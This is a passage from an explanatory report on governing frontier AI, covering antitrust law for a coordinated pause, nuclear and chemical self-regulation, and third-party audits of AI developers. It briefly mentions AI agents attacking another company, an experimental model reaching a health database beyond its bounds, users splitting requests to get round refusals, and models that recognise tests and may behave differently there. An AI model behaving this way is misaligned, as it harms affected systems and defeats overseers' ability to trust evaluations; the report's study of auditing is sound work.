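Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would do little to protect a pause, because a pause would also limit what companies sell.

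The administration's phrase "moat-digging" means that the companies want to protect their position from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made a similar charge on 15 September, though as a personal opinion and without naming Anthropic. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, regulation would shield established companies from new competitors. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

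Ferguson's point is strong against the two requests together but weaker against an exemption alone, which would not stop a newcomer from building a model. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried earlier that year, before Amodei's essay, to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill.

How much antitrust law holds companies back from cooperating on safety is uncertain. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust fears in off-the-record meetings, but it also accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. Companies have an incentive to blame the law because it is a more respectable excuse than rivalry. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption also suggests that the law is not the main obstacle, at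 least for some work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues, from a law firm's perspective, that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

### Comparing the remedies

Government could reduce the legal risk in four ways, which differ mostly in whom they restrain.

| Remedy | Federal agencies' suits | Suits by customers or states | Main weakness |
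|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Makes one unlikely | No protection | Often takes months |
| Agency guidance | Makes one less likely | No protection | Cannot change the law that courts apply |
| Narrow exemption | Partial protection | A defence that companies have to prove | Needs an act of Congress |
| Legal mandate | Strong protection | Strong protection | Hardest to pass |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Either would suit the founders of a standards authority, who can wait for an answer, but both are much less useful to researchers who have just found a flaw in several companies' models and want to discuss it that week.

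With general guidance, companies would not have to make a separate request each time. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024, and on 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. The FTC asked which new technologies and kinds of collaboration needed guidance, including information and data sharing. Ferguson, who later said he was suspicious of an exemption, complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May. Several submissions asked for guidance on AI safety, and antitrust experts were still calling for it in mid-November.

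New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead suggests. But they could not overrule Professional Engineers, and they would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Congress found the same weakness in the 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Companies were still nervous about sharing after the statement was issued, and 20 months later Congress passed a law that expressly protected it.

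The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) follows that law. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in July. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presents it as a way for companies to share threat information and coordinate defences against China, but the text would also protect agreements to delay the training or release of AI if the delay addresses a listed risk. These risks include help with biological weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.

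Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay two models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the bill, they would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the scope of the delay, but would not need its approval. If subscribers then sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Other purposes could account for only an insubstantial part of their conduct, so a delay that also saved OpenAI a lot of money just before a share sale might fail this test. The companies would still have to fight the case, but they would have a defence that current law does not give them.

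The Justice Department could also seek to stop the delay by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An administration that believes a slowdown helps China could therefore challenge almost any long pause under the bill, even if the companies acted in good faith.

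A legal mandate would make most of these provisions unnecessary. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, developers would not need to agree with their rivals to do so. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. A mandate would also bind American developers that refuse to join a voluntary pause. Government encouragement would not provide the same legal protection. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and had tacitly approved it, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. The "morally binding" White House Accord would therefore give little protection to signatories who also agreed on a pace of development.

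### The case against any exemption

Industries have used safety and public health as cover for limiting competition before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution control to avoid competing in that area. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If a safety exemption let AI developers pool their work on safeguards, they could likewise lose their incentive to build better ones before their rivals.

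Almost all the experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a congressional antitrust exemption, and most wanted agency guidance instead. One argued that agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance, while a statute may become obsolete as the technology changes. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe by themselves. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts, so their answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

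The Senate bill addresses some of these worries by placing the burden of proof on the companies, but it leaves two gaps. Its explicit exclusion of price fixing, market division and boycotts from protection applies only to information sharing, so the purpose test would be the only safeguard against such conduct in a joint delay. The notice to the Justice Department would also be secret, so customers and smaller rivals, who are the most likely to challenge a bad delay, might never learn that it existed.

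The case against an exemption from competition law is strongest for sharing warnings and setting standards, because companies already share warnings under existing law and guidance could reduce the legal risk of both. The case is weaker for a joint pause, because companies that followed guidance could still face private lawsuits. Someone who wants the leading developers to pause together but opposes an exemption should therefore support a mandate to pause.

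### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. EU law treats some agreements as restrictions "by object", so the authorities need not prove any actual effect on competition. Even these can be lawful if they meet four conditions: they bring technical or economic progress or a similar gain, consumers get a fair share of it, the restriction is indispensable, and some competition remains. Companies could therefore defend a pause by pointing to its benefits, which the American per se rule does not allow. They could argue that their subscribers share in the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe, because one would harm them too.

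Meeting all four conditions would be hard for an agreement to pause AI development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause would have a different aim, but it would also limit technical development.

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban and similar conditions. In 2023 the UK's competition authority published lenient guidance for agreements on climate change and offered informal advice on them, but neither covers AI safety. The act also lets a minister exclude agreements from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. Ministers used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic, so the UK could permit an AI pause without passing a new act.

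In both places, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and an American exemption would not apply there. Companies that paused worldwide would have to satisfy all three legal systems.

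## What self-regulation achieved in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear utilities and chemical makers tried something like the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Each industry began to police itself after a disaster, because the public blamed every company for one company's accident. The nuclear scheme probably made plants safer. The chemical scheme seems not to have reduced pollution, though it may have prevented accidents.

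### Inspections and grades at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, says each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards the utilities saw that one badly run plant could put them all out of business.

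In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described its inspections. INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection alone. Inspectors who run similar plants are hard to fool and can take good ideas back to their own plants. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more weeks on their report. Their work on site included watching operators handle simulated emergencies.

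INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO publicly recognized only the plants with a 1, about 40% of the total. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

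INPO keeps the grades from the public on the grounds that plant staff speak frankly only if outsiders cannot use what they say. As a result, people who live near a plant cannot learn its grade, and independent researchers cannot check whether low grades predict trouble.

INPO costs its members little. Its 2010 budget of $99 million was less than $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple scram (an emergency shutdown) costs roughly $10 million. A utility that avoids one scram per reactor every ten years therefore recovers its dues, though not the cost of the staff it lends or the repairs it makes.

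### The penalties behind the peer pressure

Low INPO grades also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities jointly own, insures them against damage to their own plants and charges less for plants with good grades. (A separate pool covers harm to the public.) A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equally good oversight, and would risk losing its cover. NEIL could once see the grades only at INPO's office. It now receives copies of the inspection reports, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which INPO wrote the section about itself. INPO can also complain to a utility's board and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership.

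The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. If a utility does not report a breach of federal rules that INPO has found, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

The Peach Bottom case in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depends on the NRC. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the problems continued until the NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had pressed the company for more than two years without success and prevailed only once the plant was earning nothing, though the industry remembers the case as proof of INPO's power.

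*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and cites the argument that the industry keeps regulating itself because it constantly faces the threat of stricter regulation. But the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can be impartial when the industry funds it. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry had also captured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

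An episode at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supports the critics. In 2001 NRC inspectors suspected corrosion there and drafted an order to shut the plant. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held off on issuing the order, partly to protect the plant's finances. In February 2002 workers found that leaking fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor vessel. INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades by then, but it began special inspections for this type of leak only in 2003.

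The NRC is now preparing to inspect less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has justified the cuts by pointing to the industry's robust safety culture. This reasoning is circular if utilities obey INPO partly because they fear the NRC.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

Nuclear plants have improved. By 2011, scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) were much rarer than in the 1980s, and the oil spill commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their earlier level. In the *Tenth National Report*, INPO says that far fewer plants now receive low grades, though scrams rose enough in 2024 for it to investigate.

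INPO's contribution to this is harder to measure. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity and specialist companies bought up plants. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and these purchases to a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly through fewer and shorter outages, the kind of improvement INPO also claims. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to it, but such results depend on what the researchers assume would have happened without INPO.

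Meltdowns are too rare to show whether INPO made reactors safer. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year. A fleet of 100 reactors then has a 90% chance of going a decade without one. If INPO halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 95%, so a decade without a meltdown is weak evidence that INPO helped. Cases such as Peach Bottom are better evidence, because one can follow what INPO's inspectors found and what happened to the managers.

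### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no emissions targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much and assessed its own progress. It could comply by using less office paper. When researchers first studied the results, the association had not expelled any member for falling short, partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may punish each other. An AI standards authority would have the same problem.

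In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions figures that federal law requires plants to report, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

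The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is uncertain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have seemed to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more honestly. But King and Lenox found no benefit from membership in any of their models. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that they would probably have made without joining.

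In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used a longer period and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method put the number prevented at 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but a difference between accidents and pollution is plausible because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other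 people.

### What outside certification changed

From 2005, the programme required outside certifiers to check members' headquarters and plants. Members also had to report performance data for publication, according to Quality Digest. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

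Later studies give little support for the idea that third-party certification improved plants' performance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, although accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

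A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company can have a good system for tracking emissions without reducing them. An AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had a safety policy and a committee to review it would make the same mistake.

### Why the results differed

King and Lenox suspected that INPO did better because an informed outsider could punish its members. They drew on Rees, who also noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

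| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2011, all members | About 1,500, of which at most 160 were members |
| Shared reputation | One accident threatens every plant | Most of the public did not tell companies apart |
| Observable performance | Inspectors on site, with the same data from every plant | Members assessed themselves |
| Sanctions | Grades, insurance premiums, suspension | Expulsion, which the association never used |
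| Regulator | Could shut a plant | Did not enforce the codes |

Companies in each industry shared a reputation, so that alone cannot have been enough to make self-regulation work. With only two cases, nobody can tell which of the differences between the industries mattered most.

### Frontier AI compared

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power is a useful guide for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and argue that voluntary schemes can play an important role. RAND is more doubtful, because competitive pressure may undermine AI companies' voluntary promises on security. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the comparison and lists critics who reject it, including Kaushik,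 Stewart, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero. They object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly. Many of these objections are to treating AI like nuclear weapons, and they matter less for a body that inspects willing members. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) counts only a handful of frontier developers. But a reactor company needs a federal licence, so INPO knows years ahead which companies will enter the industry, whereas a new AI developer can start without anyone's permission. Even INPO has trouble signing up newcomers. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined its programme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower became the first maker of advanced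 reactors to join INPO as a full member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

It is less clear that AI developers are hostages of each other. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that he saw a common danger. But a customer worried by such an incident can switch from ChatGPT to Claude the same day, so one developer's accident may benefit its competitors. Utilities seldom competed for customers this way. King and Lenox also warn that an industry protecting its reputation can try to sway public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem.

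Performance is much harder to compare in AI than in nuclear power. INPO tracks emergency shutdowns and radiation doses at plants that use a few well-known designs. AI developers have not agreed on a measure of capability, let alone safety, as the dispute over perplexity showed. Their products also change faster than INPO inspects plants. OpenAI was still testing Astra in August 2026 and had shelved its successor by the end of September, a period not much longer than a single INPO inspection.

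Sanctions in AI would resemble those in the chemical industry, because a developer could leave the planned standards authority without losing its insurance or its right to operate.

The largest gap is that no American agency can license frontier developers and shut them down, as the NRC can with nuclear plants. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the existing measures: voluntary commitments, state laws such as California's, and tests before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's plan would strengthen the centre, write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. A stronger centre could be the informed outsider that King and Lenox wanted, if it could act on what it found. But the plan would also remove the threat of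 stricter state laws, and a similar threat helped keep the nuclear utilities in line. The EU is closer to having a regulator like the NRC, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers and restrict their models.

Developers could copy some of INPO's methods without any regulator, such as grading each other's safeguards in private and making the chief executive with the worst grade explain it to the others. Peer inspection would be harder. The oil spill commission heard that oil companies might not let competitors' engineers see their technology, and AI developers have more secrets to protect. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a good deal about its next model. Even if Anthropic accepted that, antitrust lawyers would object. AI developers would therefore probably need inspectors who do not work for a rival.

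## What an audit of an AI developer examines and proves

An auditor from outside the industry can inspect an AI company without revealing its secrets to a rival. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank founded on the idea that AI companies should not evaluate their own work (Fortune, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make third-party audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

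Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as verifying what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. If Google says it spent six weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a virus, the auditor checks whether Google did that testing and judges whether the tests were good enough. Both tasks require deep access to information that the company does not publish.

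### From the claim to the published conclusion

METR's review in spring 2026 shows how the stages work in practice. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. AI that does research by itself could advance AI or weapons faster than safeguards can keep up. Anthropic's main argument was that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. An auditor can check a claim like that, unlike a claim that a model is "safe".

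METR's criteria in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) were whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed with each claim. It considered a flaw critical only if the flaw led METR to disagree with the main conclusion. Auditors can also use laws, industry standards and the company's own safety policy as criteria. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, so for now a company audited against its own policy can do well by promising little.

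Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document that included an internal review, the questions from a staff survey and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

A full audit would include new tests of the model and interviews with staff. METR ran no new tests for this review, though it had already measured how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete. It focused on Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had come to rely on the survey because the model scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for those tests to rule anything out.

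METR found several faults in the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five, but not to colleagues whose answers were reassuring, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI that ran every experiment while people only chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

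METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR agreed because of its own measurements, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A simple pass or fail would have hidden the difference between METR's view of the risk and its view of the evidence.

The last stage is publication. Anthropic saw a draft and could correct errors, as is normal in an audit. It also had the right to redact the review and, unusually for an audit, to veto all of it, but it did neither. METR expected Anthropic to correct its own public account of the survey, which would be a small but definite effect of the review.

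Later in 2026 METR examined Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much uncertainty it left out.

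Readers may still have to trust an auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publish at least the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. A clear statement of scope helps even when the audit is limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the company's own internal report.

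Companies seldom show that they have acted on outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so 86% is an upper limit on the share they ignored. But outsiders cannot tell which ones they fixed, and few of the evaluators had any formal way to follow up.

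### Why one model is too little to audit

Most outside assessments so far have examined individual models. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the danger the company poses.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. The developer may also have an internal research version without those refusals, or a special version for one customer. An audit limited to released products would have missed the experimental OpenAI model that got into the database of Australia's health system. The chatbot may also change a week after the audit if an engineer loosens a filter or connects it to a new tool. It may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with the same project when a user splits it into harmless-looking requests.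 And its refusals offer no protection against a thief who copies the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and runs them without filters.

The auditor therefore has to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's decision-making together. The auditor can find a large training run that nobody mentioned in records of computing use, or learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a check that the written policy requires. For GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld after its own tests, a company-level audit would have examined who could overrule the safety team, as well as whether the tests were sound.

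This is a much bigger job than testing a model, and there is no agreed method yet for combining such different evidence into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues accept that this is hard, and propose requiring auditors to state how much confidence each audit can support.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the more the auditor checks the company's claims directly instead of relying on them.

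| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception | What a clean result justifies believing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Very low: takes most company statements on trust | One system has no glaring fault that standard tests would reveal |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; training, testing and decision records; staff interviews | Some: catches sloppiness and selective reporting, but not skilled fraud | The company does what it says in the areas sampled |
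| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and records; authority to examine anything | High: catches most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring | The conclusion about the company is very likely true |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; unannounced inspections by several teams | Very high: catches even fairly small hidden training runs | The company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat |

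They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when they wrote, and they count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models.

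Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. This group could be defined as companies that, within the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Their models have the newest abilities, which people understand least, so an undetected mistake could do more harm. AAL-2 is also the first level at which the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, confirms that the audited model is the one customers use and compares written policy with what staff do. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. The evaluators who now work inside some AI companies may come close to it.

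AAL-3 and AAL-4 need tools that did not exist in January, such as a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

The recommendation makes sense for ordinary safety claims, but AAL-2 is too weak for a pacing agreement. A company that secretly breaks such an agreement would do so with a hidden training run, which AAL-2 can miss. Rivals who distrust each other would need at least AAL-3, and Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 for any agreement between the United States and China. The audits that companies can buy today therefore cannot verify that a rival is keeping to a pacing agreement.

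### What existing certificates and evaluations check

Three existing instruments give outside assurance about AI, but each examines only part of what a company-level audit would cover.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A certifier reads the documents, then checks that staff follow the procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with very different safety standards can both pass.

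Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That does not mean the certifier made a mistake, because the standard requires a process for finding and correcting faults, and the company did eventually find this one. But a customer who took the certificate as proof that the classifiers worked would have been wrong. Certification of chemical plants had the same weakness.

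AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents, such as a program that handles an airline's refunds. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the applicant's safeguards, and testers attack the agent at least every three months to see whether, for example, it leaks a passenger's details. The certificate lasts a year. Repeated attacks are better evidence than a written policy, but they reveal far more about how the agent behaves within its restrictions than about what the underlying model could do without them. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

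The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the models themselves. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories test their models for these dangers and bring in qualified independent evaluators, who should get enough access, time and information to do the work.

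The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable when good evaluators are scarce, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether they apply. The results go into a report for the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

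An evaluation under the code can show that a model gave little help with a nerve agent, but it does not necessarily show whether the company followed its own rules when it released the model. An AAL-2 audit would check that. The code is still useful to auditors as a set of criteria because its scope is wider. Brundage and colleagues found that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, whereas the California and New York laws on frontier AI cover the first two only in part.

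### How much a clean result proves

The value of a clean result depends on how often companies make false claims and how often the audit catches them. Suppose 10% of claims like Anthropic's are false, and an audit catches 60% of false claims while wrongly flagging 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false, and the audit passes 40 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 true claims. A claim that passes therefore has a 40 in 895 chance, about 4.5%, of being false.

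If the audit catches 90% of false claims, it passes only ten of them, and the chance that a passed claim is false falls to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%. That is nearly three-quarters lower than with the weaker audit. Adverse results can also be wrong. The weaker audit flags 60 false claims and 45 true ones, so 43% of the companies it flags have made a true claim. This is a good reason to let a company respond to a draft before publication.

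The calculation changes if some companies lie. Suppose half of the false claims are deliberate, and the auditor, who takes most statements on trust, catches only 10% of those but still catches 60% of honest mistakes. The audit then passes 65 false claims out of 1,000 claims, and a claim that passes still has a 7% chance of being false. Companies with something to hide also have the most reason to choose an undemanding audit, so the starting assumption that 10% of claims are false is too low for such audits.

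All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often audits of AI developers catch false claims. One way to find out is to have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. If two good teams often disagree, at least one of them is missing things.

### Tests that mislead the auditor

A benchmark may be too easy, may have leaked into the model's training data or may measure something other than the danger in question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reported that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a model reaches the top score, the test can no longer show that it is below a dangerous level. Auditors then rely on weaker evidence, as Anthropic did with its survey.

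Rare failures are hard to find even with a good test. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts, an auditor who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. A million such attempts by users would produce about 1,000 failures. Attackers also look for weak spots, so auditors need both a fixed list of prompts and people who search for new attacks.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this kind of deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the car maker whose diesel engines cut their emissions only when software detected a laboratory test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and of real use, one at a time, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. For a randomly chosen record of each kind,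 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test the higher probability about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily exploit it, but an auditor can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards.

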